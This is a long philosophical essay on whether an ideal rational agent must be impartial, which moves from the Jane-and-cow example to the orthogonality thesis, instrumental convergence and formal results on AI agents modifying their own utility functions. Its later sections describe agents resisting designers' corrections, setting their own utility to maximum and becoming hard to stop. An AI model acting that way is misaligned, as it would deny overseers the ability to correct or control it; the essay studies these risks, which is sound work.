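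Agent-relative aims need not be selfish. Korsgaard discusses a test that Bernard Williams proposed for egoistic desires, which is to write the desire in the form "I want that …" and see whether "I" appears again in the description of what the person wants. It does if someone wants to be the one who discovers a cure for cancer, even if he will never benefit from it, or if a masochist wants himself to suffer. A patriot who wants his own country to be free and a mother who wants her own child to be safe also have agent-relative aims. The agent-neutral versions would be that countries are free and that children are safe. If only agent-neutral aims were rational, Jane's special concern for herself would be irrational, and so would the mother's for her child, except where the mother's concern happened to be best for children in general.

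Moore would have accepted the restriction to neutral aims for ultimate ends. He could see no sense in which something could be an ultimate rational end for one person but not for another. He thought that calling something an ultimate rational end means that it is truly good in itself, and if Jane's pleasure is good in itself, it is not good only for Jane.

Sidgwick distinguished two egoists. The first says that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe. Sidgwick could reply that her happiness cannot be a more important part of the universal good than anyone else's equal happiness, which leads her towards U_A. The second says only that she ought to take her own happiness as her ultimate end. Sidgwick saw no argument that could move her, because nobody can prove that the difference between her happiness and another's is not all-important for her. A utilitarian can only show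 her that helping others often makes her happier.

This more cautious egoist can even accept Sidgwick's axiom of justice, that we ought to treat similar cases similarly, because she thinks that Bob should pursue his own pleasure just as she pursues hers. But she cannot support U_J by saying that her pleasure is simply a good thing, because the cow's pleasure would then be a good thing too.

### Taking the function as given

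GloriaSidorum replied to davidpearce that U_J includes the hangover but not the cow. A Jane who holds U_J can therefore ignore the cow without inconsistency.

But the same reply would excuse the drink if someone gave Jane U_N. U_N gives the hangover no weight, so a Jane who holds it can ignore tomorrow without inconsistency. GloriaSidorum could say that heavy drinking is a bad way to pursue U_J, but not that a woman who cares only about tonight is irrational. Someone who thinks that instrumental rationality never covers the choice of a utility function can accept this. It is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to defend U_J as the sensible choice, because saying that Jane was "given" U_J does not explain why she should have been given it rather than U_N.

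### Units that make contracts

khafra offered an explanation of why we take the whole person as the unit. We could, he observed, treat Jane at each moment as a separate agent and call the pension thief a "bastard" for robbing somebody else. Or we could treat all sentient beings as one agent and call an ordinary thief merely stupid. We could even call a left hand a thief if it tossed away a coin that the right hand had thrown to it. But persons can usually reproduce and make enforceable contracts. Time-slices of persons, hands and the class of all sentient beings cannot. khafra argued that agents with these abilities outcompete others for the same resources, so a theory of rationality that ignores them will leave its followers behind.

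This plausibly explains why we find it natural to think in terms of persons. Jane tonight can promise Jane tomorrow a quiet morning, but Jane tomorrow cannot sue her for breaking the promise. But the ability to make contracts gives odd results as a standard of rationality. Companies make enforceable contracts and compete very effectively, yet an accountant can be rational without making her employer's profits her final end. And a castaway who will never have children or sign another contract would still be foolish to drink all her water on the first day.

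davidpearce objected that slaveholders could have defended themselves in the same way, by ranking agents according to their power to get what they want. He thought that how an ideal agent should act was a separate question from what mechanism could make people act like one. khafra was prepared to accept part of this. He doubted that people today are any more rational than the average nineteenth-century plantation owner, and he attributed concern for others to human nature, which natural selection has shaped. That is consistent, but it means giving up the claim that Jane's treatment of her slaves is a failure of reason. Nor does it help U_J, since the same process of selection made people discount their own distant futures.

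### Compensation within a life

Brink defends the egoist's position by asking whether the person who makes a sacrifice is compensated for it. If Jane has a tooth filled, she suffers now and benefits later, so she is compensated automatically. If she gives up a hamburger for the cow's sake, the cow benefits and Jane gets nothing in return unless the cow somehow compensates her. On this account, premise 3 is false because it can matter whose pain it is even though it does not matter when the pain occurs.

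Robert Nozick and John Rawls had used a similar idea against utilitarianism. They objected that it balances one person's losses against another's gains as though both belonged to a single person, and so fails to account for the separateness of persons.

Someone who holds U_N can answer that the parts of a life are separate too: the part of Jane that gives up the drink tonight is not the part that will feel better tomorrow. Brink replies that if the parts of a life have separate claims, this supports some kind of fairness between them, such as making the worst part as good as possible, rather than always favouring the present.

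He also doubts that parts of a person are the right things to compensate. A momentary Jane does not last long enough to act or to be compensated. A longer stretch, such as Jane this week, does, but every moment falls within countless overlapping stretches, and it is unclear which of them must be compensated. Brink compares them to the strands of a rope. We can pick out a strand, but the rope is the more obvious thing to pick out. Jane tonight can act as a representative of the whole Jane, even though the whole Jane is not present when she decides whether to drink. In the same way, we say that a nation acts when its officials declare war, even though its whole population is not present.

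This is the best reply an egoist has, but it makes prudence depend on a disputed account of what a person is. Parfit thought that a person's identity over time consists in psychological continuity, built up from links such as memories and intentions. Because these links usually weaken over long periods, he held that a person may rationally care less about her distant future. Parfit (1986), in *Comments*, went further and suggested that compensation between moments of one life is as problematic as compensation between people. Brink answers that the near and distant future are equally parts of a person's life, so she should care about them equally. Nulty (2026), in *Temporal Integration and the Basis of Moral Equality*, cites research in which people differed greatly in how connected they felt to their future selves. If concern should follow such connections, and Jane's are weaker than Bob's,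 prudence may require less of her than of him.

davidpearce believed that a sophisticated follower of Parfit would be less inclined to favour herself. He was right that Parfit's account makes the boundary between persons seem less deep, but it does not make the boundary irrelevant. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, rejected as "too strong" the claim that psychological continuity has no value in itself. Without the links of memory and intention, he wrote, we could neither act nor plan nor even think. Jane has many such links with the woman who will wake up with a hangover and none with the cow, so she can accept Parfit's account and still care more about the hangover.

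The idea of compensation also does little to defend eating the hamburger. It explains why Jane might refuse to make sacrifices for the cow, but when she orders the hamburger, the cow bears the loss for her benefit and nobody compensates it. Nozick objected to forcing such losses on people, and if his objection applied to cows, it would count against Jane's dinner. The separateness of persons also doesn't rule out adding up benefits and losses across different lives. *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory* (Brink, 1993) argues that this separateness is compatible with a version of utilitarianism that gives priority to the worse off. If that version included animals, the cow's pain might matter even more than it does under U_A.

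### Requiring neither concern

A present-aim theorist can accept the parity and reject premise 1. Jane has a reason to avoid the hangover if she now cares about tomorrow, and a reason to spare the cow if she now cares about cows. As *Incompletely Relative Rationality* points out, most of us care about our future selves, but most of us are also at least mildly altruistic. Neither fact shows that someone without these concerns is irrational.

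davidpearce anticipated this reply and thought that a single moment would be an "extraordinarily impoverished" basis for a theory of ideal agents. But an aim that Jane has now need not be about now. Tonight she can want a decent pension, or want the rainforests to outlive her. A theory based on her present aims can take account of the distant future as long as she cares about it, and it is impoverished only if she is.

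The woman who does not care about her future is the real difficulty for present-aim theorists who follow Hume. They cannot call her irrational for emptying her pension fund, or Proximus irrational for choosing agony next month over a pinprick today. *Incompletely Relative Rationality* quotes the philosopher John McDowell, who found it unclear whether we can make sense of someone otherwise rational who cannot see how facts about his future could by themselves give him reasons. Parfit considered a version of the theory on which some desires are irrational or rationally required. Its defenders could call Proximus irrational, but they would then have to say whether concern for others is also required, which is the question the parity argument raised.

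### How much the argument supports U_A

Logic alone does not settle whether Jane must weigh the cow's pain. Someone who is certain that the pension thief is irrational, and who finds Brink's reply unconvincing, has good reason to think she must. But someone equally certain that a person may ignore a cow's pain can conclude instead that the thief is not irrational. Brink's reply seems strong enough to keep the argument from forcing Jane to give up U_J, since it is at least relevant that she will be the one with the headache. But the reply depends on a claim about which pains give a person reasons. That claim does not follow from the instruction to take effective means to one's ends, which Jane could follow just as well with U_N. So U_J, like U_A, assumes more than instrumental rationality.

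Even if all three premises are true, they do not show that Jane must adopt U_A. Nagel was wary of adding up everybody's interests as if they belonged to one person, although Brink thinks Nagel's reliance on parity commits him to it. davidpearce's Jill acts on the strongest preference, which may not produce the most pleasure. The conclusion requires only that Jane give the cow's pain some weight. If she gave it half the weight of her own, the hamburger would score 3 − 25 = −22 and the vegetables 1, so she would order the vegetables without holding U_A.

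## Would complete knowledge make an agent impartial?

According to the parity argument, Jane should treat the cow's pain as she treats her own pain tomorrow, but she can refuse because tomorrow's pain will be hers. davidpearce's second argument does not depend on this comparison. He thought Jane can hold "maximise Jane's pleasure" (U_J) only because she does not fully know what the cow's experience is like, and that an ideal agent would know. If he is right, U_J depends on ignorance, and even a follower of Hume could find fault with it. But an agent can apparently know exactly how much another being wants something without wanting it too. The same problem comes up in a debate about whether high intelligence in a machine is compatible with any goal.

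### What Jane does not know about the cow

davidpearce started from the premise that an ideal agent represents the world accurately. The world includes experiences as well as brains and knives, so a description of a slaughterhouse is incomplete if it leaves out what it is like to be the cow. He called these missing truths first-person facts, and thought that anyone who fully grasped the cow's wish not to have her throat slit could not disregard it. In his view, Jane's choice of the hamburger therefore shows a lack of knowledge, not only of altruism.

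He compared fully informed agents to mirror-touch synaesthetes, people who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else being touched. He suggested that two fully informed agents who still disagreed would be like two such people having a fist fight.

A commenter called notsonewuser described killing insects in the house and burning ants with a magnifying glass, knowing that the ants suffered and enjoying it partly because they did. No fact about ants would change this attitude. davidpearce replied that a person can represent another creature's experience more or less faithfully, and that someone who finds its panic enjoyable has misrepresented it. He said that an electrode in the right part of the brain can make everything seem funny, even one's own child drowning, but that one learns nothing about drowning from the amusement. notsonewuser later suggested that Jane's picture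 of the cow is like a file that has lost detail in compression. davidpearce agreed and said that an ideally rational Jane would correct for the lost detail before acting.

This correction matters if Jane holds "maximise pleasure" (U_A). If she thinks the hamburger deprives the cow of 1 unit of pleasure when it really deprives it of 50, she will score the hamburger at 3 − 1 = 2, prefer it to the vegetables at 1, and make a serious mistake by her own standard. If she holds U_J, the correction changes nothing, because the cow's loss does not enter the calculation. Better information about the cow improves the choices of someone who already cares about cows, but does not by itself give anyone else a reason to care.

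### From representing a preference to being moved by it

People often use accurate knowledge of a preference against the person who has it. An art dealer who knows how badly a collector wants a painting raises the price, and a torturer relies on knowing what hurts. davidpearce would say that the dealer and the torturer know about these preferences but don't experience them, so his argument depends on the stronger claim that representing a pain completely means feeling it.

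Suppose a device gives Jane, as she orders, an exact copy of whatever the cow will suffer as a result. To keep the sums simple, assume that the cow's 50 units are all pain. The hamburger now scores 3 − 50 = −47 on U_J, and the vegetables still score 1. Jane orders the vegetables, as davidpearce would predict. But she still holds U_J, and the cow's pain counts only because a copy of it has become Jane's own. (On U_A the hamburger would score −97, since Jane and the cow would both suffer.)

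Suppose the device has a switch. With the copy turned off, the hamburger gives Jane 3 units again, so she maximizes U_J by turning the copy off and ordering the hamburger. This does not maximize U_A, because the cow would suffer just as much. Mirror-touch synaesthetes may avoid fist fights for a similarly selfish reason, since they would feel pain when they punched somebody.

notsonewuser would not have agreed to a rewired brain that felt empathy for ants. davidpearce compared this to refusing to learn quantum physics, and thought that anyone who aspires to be an ideal agent must want the most faithful representation available. But Jane has already felt the pain when she reaches for the switch, so she knows how bad it is. A patient who has had a tooth drilled without an anaesthetic, and asks for one next time, is avoiding pain and not knowledge.

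davidpearce could answer that her memory of the pain is already a poor copy. Complete knowledge would then require her to go on feeling everything that every creature feels. An agent like that might well behave impartially, but only because everybody's suffering had become hers. She would not have discovered an error in U_J.

### The paperclip maximiser

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, answered davidpearce with the stock example of a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He took accurate modelling to mean accurate prediction. The machine would understand people's minds as far as this helped it to make paperclips, and would know a person's deepest secrets if it needed them to persuade that person. This knowledge would not move it, because such facts are not part of its final values. A person's point of view, in his words, is "not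 a future paperclip". Similarly, he knew exactly why a villain in his fiction wanted to kill people, but felt no urge to kill anyone himself.

In terms of expected utility, learning about human minds can change the probabilities the machine assigns to outcomes. For example, it may find that flattery gets it more steel than threats do. But what it learns does not change its utility function, which counts only paperclips. Similarly, learning about the cow does not change U_J.

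This does not prove that a utility function must stay fixed. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) cites the philosopher Olav Vassend's observation that nothing in formal decision theory stops an agent from revising its utilities instead of its probabilities. But davidpearce would need a rule requiring an agent that learns about a pain to start counting it, and decision theory contains no such rule.

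Yudkowsky's example is also weaker than it appears. A machine might predict everything a cow will do without feeling anything like her fear, so it might lack the first-person knowledge that davidpearce had in mind. He accepted that a "narrow" superintelligence could turn cows and humans into paperclips without understanding what this meant for them. He denied only that an agent with complete first-person and third-person knowledge could turn them into paperclips.

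He also conceded that if a shortage of paperclips caused the machine anguish far beyond anything humans can feel, it would be entitled to put its own anguish first. His standard is therefore that the strongest feeling should prevail, whoever has it. Knowing how strong each feeling is does not by itself give an agent that standard.

Another commenter argued that the machine's need to be rational would make it impartial. On this argument, the machine must care about rationality, and therefore about objectivity, to make paperclips efficiently, and nothing is objectively special about paperclips. An opponent replied that the machine can value accurate beliefs purely as a means to making paperclips. It also doesn't have to believe that paperclips are special to want them, just as a child can want her old blanket without believing it is the best blanket in the world.

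### Cow Satan

Kyre, another participant, imagined a being that has the knowledge Yudkowsky's machine might lack. "Cow Satan" has studied the slaughter of cows for centuries and has experienced it in a perfect simulation. It understands better than any cow could how much a cow wants to live, and it gives that wish zero weight. Kyre asked whether it would be irrational for Cow Satan to eat the hamburger.

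davidpearce replied that no such being could exist. He compared Cow Satan to the gods of the world's religions, whose descriptions, he thought, hide contradictions. One participant objected that people can generally build what they can imagine. Another pointed out that it is easy to think one has imagined an invisible unicorn, because the brain does not fill in the details until one asks about them.

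If davidpearce defines fully grasping a preference as sharing it, Cow Satan is a contradiction, but calling Jane ignorant is then partly repeating that she does not care about the cow, which she already admits. If he means instead that knowledge always produces concern, he needs evidence about how minds work, and some everyday evidence points the other way. Jane may clearly remember dozens of hangovers and still take another drink. He can reply that her memory is too faint, but he cannot say this of Cow Satan, whose knowledge is complete.

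Kyre added that even if complete knowledge would make every human compassionate towards cows, Jane's choice of a hamburger might not be irrational. Ten years of singing lessons might make almost anyone love opera, but people without the lessons are not irrational to dislike it. Brandt would have disagreed about the hamburger if knowing the facts would remove Jane's desire for it. But his test can give different results for different people, so it could not guarantee that every fully informed agent would be impartial.

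### Does judging that something is right move anyone to do it?

In a related dispute about moral judgement, motivational internalists hold that someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists think she may not be motivated unless she also has a suitable desire, such as a desire to do what is right. The externalist notsonewuser accepted that burning ants was immoral and still felt the desire to do it.

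Internalists can point out that it would be strange to call eating hamburgers wrong and feel no reluctance about ordering one. Externalists can reply with the example of a man with severe depression who knows he ought to visit his sister in hospital but feels no inclination to go. Many internalists therefore limit their claim to people who are practically rational, and say that depression has interfered with the man's rationality. Müller and Cannon trace the disagreement to Kant and Hume. On their reading, Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, and Hume denied this.

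Even if internalism is true, Jane could know all about the cow's pain and still order the hamburger. Internalism concerns people who judge that they ought to spare the cow, and she may not make that judgement. If she does, the motive that comes with it may be weak, and she could order the hamburger despite a slight reluctance.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) sets out three conditions for intelligence to guarantee moral conduct. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and any such agent that learns it must act on it. He calls these conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute each of them. The third is stronger than ordinary internalism, which requires only that the agent have some motivation to act on it.

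Moral realism alone does not guarantee that complete knowledge would make an agent impartial. *Against Coercion* (2026) claims that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt objective values whether or not its designers want it to. The paper also observes that people can break moral laws but not physical ones, and that praise and blame depend on this. But if people can knowingly break a moral law, knowing the law is not enough to make them obey it. To guarantee that an agent acts on the moral laws it knows, realism would have to be combined with a strong form of internalism.

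davidpearce's claim was about feeling, not judgement, and here the connection with motivation is much closer. It is hard to imagine being in agony and having no wish for it to stop. (Street's Indy, on his Tuesdays, may be an exception.) This connection holds between a pain and the being who feels it, however. It explains why the copied pain moved Jane, and also why she could free herself from it with a switch.

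An agent that met Häggström's conditions might be dangerous to Jane and the cow. He cites Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if the true morality were a form of utilitarianism that counts only pleasure, as U_A does, a superintelligent machine might have strong moral reasons to convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Doing so would kill everyone, because brains are not very efficient at producing pleasure. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would use nearly all of the accessible universe to produce pleasure but leave the Milky Way as a preserve for humans and animals.

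### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Yudkowsky's view of the paperclip maximiser is an instance of the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom meant roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. Critics used Parfit's Tuesday man to attack this thesis. Müller and Cannon take "more or less" to exclude paradoxical cases, such as a very intelligent agent whose goal implies making itself less intelligent.

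Hume's theory that beliefs cannot motivate without a desire would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom did not want to depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also reason perfectly about means but lack a faculty it would need to fully understand moral facts.

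That last possibility means that Bostrom and davidpearce could both be right. An extremely capable agent could pursue paperclips because it did not fully understand what pain is like, while an agent that did would be impartial. The orthogonality thesis therefore does not refute the argument from first-person facts. Only a case like Cow Satan, where the agent has complete knowledge, would refute it.

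The orthogonality thesis is also about what is possible, not what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that some people defend the modest claim that intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour, but then rely on a stronger one and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) separates the two claims. He takes orthogonality to mean that training a system to be very intelligent does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. He treats the difficulty of giving a system the goals one wants as a further question, and is unsure of the answer.

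Defenders can strengthen the thesis without making claims about probabilities. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. One example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises whatever reward it is given, though nobody could build one in practice. The paper then argues that if humans can build human-level AI, they can give it a very wide range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly. The later claims matter more to engineers, but the first is enough to challenge the view that intelligence always brings impartiality.

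In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that anyone who argues that such machines would be dangerous must also show that acquiring vast resources would promote almost any goal a machine might have. He argues that the leading philosophical accounts of what it is to promote a goal do not support this claim.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that severely misaligned systems are likely, partly because language models understand morality quite well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that such a system would not misunderstand its instructions in that way. It is much weaker evidence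 about what the system would do if it could act, since Cow Satan could also explain clearly why slaughter is terrible for cows.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon claim that a common argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. In the first premise, "intelligence" refers to general intelligence, which covers virtually everything humans think about, while in the second it refers only to the ability to find means to a given goal. They think both premises are true when read this way, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

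They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep asking which battles are worth fighting. They argue that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would have to think like the general. They imagine a superintelligent Go player that realizes it could win by robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or by killing everyone. They ask why a machine that can consider options outside the game could not also notice that some things matter more than winning at Go.

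Häggström replies that the machine can consider any thought that a human can, but that considering a thought is different from accepting it. A more intelligent agent can consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to accept it. Suppose the thought is that killing all humans has "negative utility", other things being equal. If this means that the machine would win fewer games, it is false, because the number of games is held equal. If it means that there would be less pleasure in the world, the machine can agree and carry on, because it cares only about Go. Jane can likewise accept that the hamburger scores 48 units less than the vegetables on U_A and still order it.

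Häggström also thinks that a machine reflecting on its goals would be much like Jane when someone offered her the pill, and would normally judge by the goal it already has. He acknowledges that this reply is partly circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser could not recognise that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal, Häggström answered that a machine that switched for that reason had never really been a paperclip maximiser. This answer assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable goal of that kind, which someone who accepts the Tall Order would deny.

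Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea that intelligent agents revising their goals might each settle on one of several stable goals. The agents would then not all reach the same goal, but they could not keep just any goal either. Reflection might, for instance, rule out indifference to future Tuesdays but allow both U_J and U_A.

Müller and Cannon are right that an agent able to think about everything could think about its goals, but they do not show that it would find a reason to change them. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) avoids the problem by defining intelligence as optimising within a goal and wisdom as governing that optimisation, and it accepts that an agent could have either without the other. Under these definitions, the orthogonality thesis is almost trivially true, and whether Jane should hold U_J becomes a question about wisdom.

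### Are values part of intelligence?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence and values are not separate in real systems. Language models learn from human writing, which contains people's values as well as their knowledge, and they learn to choose answers that are both correct and acceptable. If asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, a very clever model might propose new materials and better machines, but Heylighen thinks there is no chance that it would propose using human flesh.

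*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study of how AI models handle dilemmas based on science fiction, similarly interprets its results as a challenge to orthogonality, suggesting that systems naturally acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence. But developers train language models to behave acceptably as well as to be capable, so finding both qualities in one model does not show that one produces the other, or that nobody could build a system with only one of them.

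Heylighen's deeper argument is based on what AI researchers call the frame problem. An agent in the real world faces far too many possible sequences of events to examine them all, so it needs some way to ignore what is irrelevant. He thinks values do this for living things. A paperclip maximiser that tried to remove every obstacle to its goal would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and countless other things. If it replaced wood with metal because of the termites, it would have more trouble with rust. No physical computer could work through all the combinations, so Heylighen concludes that an agent obsessed with a single goal would not be very intelligent.

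This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could build a machine that literally calculates the best way to make paperclips, but a weaker reason to think that an intelligent agent must have humane values. A sense of relevance need not be a moral sense, since a competent poisoner also ignores irrelevant facts such as sunspots. And the argument does not apply to the ideal agent of decision theory, who has unlimited computing power and could examine every combination, whether her utility function counted paperclips, her own pleasure or everyone's.

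## Would an ideal agent keep the utility function it has?

An ideal agent who could examine every combination of events could also predict the effects of changing her own utility function. When someone offered Jane a pill that would replace "maximise Jane's pleasure" (U_J) with "maximise pleasure" (U_A), she had reason to refuse it if she judged by U_J. Several AI researchers have argued that any sufficiently rational agent would refuse such a pill, whatever its goals. Their proofs hold for an agent that foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its present function. In 2025, three philosophers objected that an agent who gives up a goal does nothing instrumentally irrational. Their objection seems right for some human goals, but not for U_J or U_A.

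### A pill and a hundred dinners

Suppose Jane will eat 100 dinners and choose either the hamburger or the vegetables each time. With the earlier figures, the hamburger scores 3 on U_J and −47 on U_A, and the vegetables score 1 on both. The pill changes her utility function and has no other effects. She will order 100 hamburgers if she has U_J and 100 plates of vegetables if she has U_A.

| | Jane has U_J and eats hamburgers | Jane has U_A and eats vegetables |
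|---|---|---|
| Total by U_J | 300 | 100 |
| Total by U_A | −4,700 | 100 |

If Jane starts with U_J, keeping it is worth 300 to her and switching is worth 100, so she refuses the pill. If she starts with U_A and is offered the reverse pill, keeping U_A is worth 100 and switching is worth −4,700, so she refuses that too. She would lose 4,800 units by giving up U_A and only 200 by giving up U_J, but the larger loss comes from counting the cows, so it gives a Jane who holds U_J no reason to switch.

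The same thing happens with other functions. Let U and V be any two utility functions. An ideal agent with U picks whatever scores best on U, so nobody facing the same options can do better by U than she does:

EU by U of the choices she makes with U ≥ EU by U of the choices she makes with V

An agent who wants postage stamps should therefore keep wanting them, and a man who does not mind pain on future Tuesdays should remain indifferent to it. Since every utility function passes this test, passing it cannot show that Jane started with the right one.

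The inequality assumes that Jane's utility function affects the world only through her own choices, which may not be true if other people react to what she wants. It also allows ties, so she has no reason to refuse a pill that wouldn't affect her orders, such as one that doubled every number in U_J or one that she took after her last dinner.

### Omohundro and Hibbard

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if its future self is still working towards it. He thought such a system would also protect its utility function from corruption by other agents. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives a short version of the argument for AI systems that it describes as fixated on a single function. It argues that such a system will never choose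 an action that it predicts will alter the function, because the system would then stop maximising the function.

Omohundro's claim is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that certain goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of other goals. Tarsney mentions keeping one's final goals and staying alive as commonly suggested examples.

Omohundro did not offer a mathematical proof, but Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a similar conclusion for a formal model. Under "some usual assumptions", agents that can modify their utility functions will not choose to do so. The paper is mainly about a different problem, which involves Ring and Orseau's hypothetical "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter what it observes. If an agent's utility function scores its observations, the box can give it a perfect score of 1 at every step.

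Suppose the agent would average 0.65 without the box and thinks the box exists with probability P. Ring and Orseau calculate that trying to use the box is worth at least P, and doing without it is worth at most 0.65P + (1 − P), so the agent prefers the box if P is above about 0.74.

Hibbard's remedy was to have the utility function score the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He gave the example of his dogs, whose happiness he cared about. He could not see or hear them as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, so he judged them reasonably happy. A film of happy dogs would not have been a substitute. Similarly, Jane cannot raise her score on U_A by avoiding slaughterhouses, because U_A scores what the cows feel and not just the suffering she sees.

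### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when Omohundro's argument fails. In their model, an agent alternates forever between acting and receiving information from its environment. Its history is everything it has done and observed so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next act for any history.

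A utility function in this model gives each history a number from 0 to 1. The agent adds up the numbers for all future steps, but multiplies each later number by a further factor of γ (between 0 and 1), so the near future counts for more. Every act combines something done in the world, such as ordering a hamburger, with a choice of utility function for the next step. An agent can keep its function by choosing the same one again.

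Let u_t be the function that the agent has at step t, and let x_t be everything that has happened by the end of that step, leaving out any changes to its utility function. The paper compares three ways of valuing an act at step t:

Hedonistic: E_same[ u_{t+1}(x_t) + γ · u_{t+2}(x_{t+1}) + γ² · u_{t+3}(x_{t+2}) + … ]

Ignorant: E_same[ u_t(x_t) + γ · u_t(x_{t+1}) + γ² · u_t(x_{t+2}) + … ]

Realistic: E_real[ u_t(x_t) + γ · u_t(x_{t+1}) + γ² · u_t(x_{t+2}) + … ]

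E is a probability-weighted average. With E_same, the agent predicts the future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions, however it modifies itself. With E_real, it predicts that each later action will be chosen by the policy it has at that time.

A hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have right after that step. An ignorant agent scores every step by its current utility function, but doesn't take into account that a new function would make it choose differently. A realistic agent also uses its current function, but takes this change in its choices into account.

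Suppose someone offers Jane a pill that replaces U_J with U_B, a function that gives every outcome the highest possible score. To keep the numbers between 0 and 1, we can use the earlier scale on which food poisoning scores 0 and a superb curry scores 1. The hamburger then scores 0.65 on U_J and the vegetables score 0.55. After taking the pill, Jane would not care what she ate. Let us say she would eat the vegetables because they were nearest. The totals for 100 dinners, without discounting, are:

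| How Jane values the future | Keep U_J | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 65 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 65 | 65 |
| Realistic | 65 | 55 |

The hedonistic Jane takes the pill because every dinner will count as bliss under her new utility function. The ignorant Jane expects to keep eating hamburgers either way, so she is indifferent and might take it by accident. The realistic Jane foresees eating 100 plates of vegetables if she takes the pill, so she refuses.

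The word "hedonistic" is a little misleading here, because the pill changes only Jane's utility function, not how much she enjoys the vegetables. If it made every dinner feel as good as the curry, that pleasure would count under U_J, and a realistic Jane would want the pill. An agent that cares only about paperclips could be hedonistic in this technical sense without feeling anything.

### What the theorems prove

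Theorem 14 in the paper generalises the hedonistic Jane's choice. Since no history can score more than 1, the largest total an agent could possibly get is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

Under the hedonistic formula, an agent that switches to a utility function that equals 1 everywhere, and keeps choosing that function, gets the highest possible total whatever it does in the world.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the danger with a highly intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. Its designer rewards it for winning and for making legal moves, and expects it to look for good moves. But a bug in the interface lets the program type a command that sets its own utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic program would type the command and then only have to make sure that nobody reversed it. In the worst case, it might care only about surviving to enjoy its score, which could make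 it hard to stop. But it might also not mind being switched off.

According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent is indifferent between any two changes to itself if everything else it does is the same. Neither its prediction of the future nor its score for that future depends on which change it makes. It could therefore damage itself badly without wanting to.

Theorem 16 supports Omohundro. If a realistic agent starts with the best policy according to its original utility function, every later policy it adopts will also choose the best acts according to that function. For the proof, suppose Jane has been choosing optimally according to U_J and considers a pill that would make her choose worse after some event that might happen next. The model gives every possible event a nonzero probability, so taking the pill would lower her expected utility as measured by U_J, and she does not take it. She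 will therefore still be choosing optimally at the next step, where the same argument applies.

The theorem allows some changes. Jane may take a pill that speeds up her arithmetic, or one that would make her order badly in a restaurant she is certain never to visit, because her utility function does not have to penalize change itself. Hibbard had shown only that at least one of the best policies involves no modification, so other policies that do involve it could be equally good by the agent's formula. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents. Their own theorem covers all the best policies of a realistic agent, however it breaks ties.

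It is unclear how much this proves about rationality. Everitt and colleagues themselves call it nearly tautological that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function, since the realistic formula is a formula for maximising that function. They wanted to tell engineers which formula to use, not to show that an agent using another one would be irrational. The hedonistic Jane, for example, uses a different formula but calculates correctly.

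A decision theorist can still object that the hedonistic Jane's formula compares 65 points under U_J with 100 under U_B, although numbers from different utility functions have no common unit. The model makes them comparable only by stipulating that every function runs from 0 to 1. If U_B were halved, it would describe the same indifferent eater, but the pill would be worth only 50. Jane's decision would then depend on the scale someone had chosen for the function. A realistic agent avoids this problem because it uses one function throughout.

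### What a realistic agent would resist

Protecting one's utility function is useful only if the function is good, but Theorem 16 holds either way. Everitt and colleagues list several problems with realistic agents. If the designers specified such an agent's utility function wrongly, it would resist their attempts to correct it. It might also explore its environment less than they intended, since trying unfamiliar things usually lowers expected utility.

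An agent may also resist learning what to value. Suppose Jane's utility function counts a unit of the cow's pleasure as a hundredth of a unit of her own. A hamburger dinner then scores 2.5, so 100 of them score 250. She knows that a week on a farm would give her a new function, U_A, which counts the cow's pleasure as equal to her own, and that she would then eat vegetables. Her present function gives 100 vegetable dinners a total score of only 100, so a realistic Jane will stay away from the farm.

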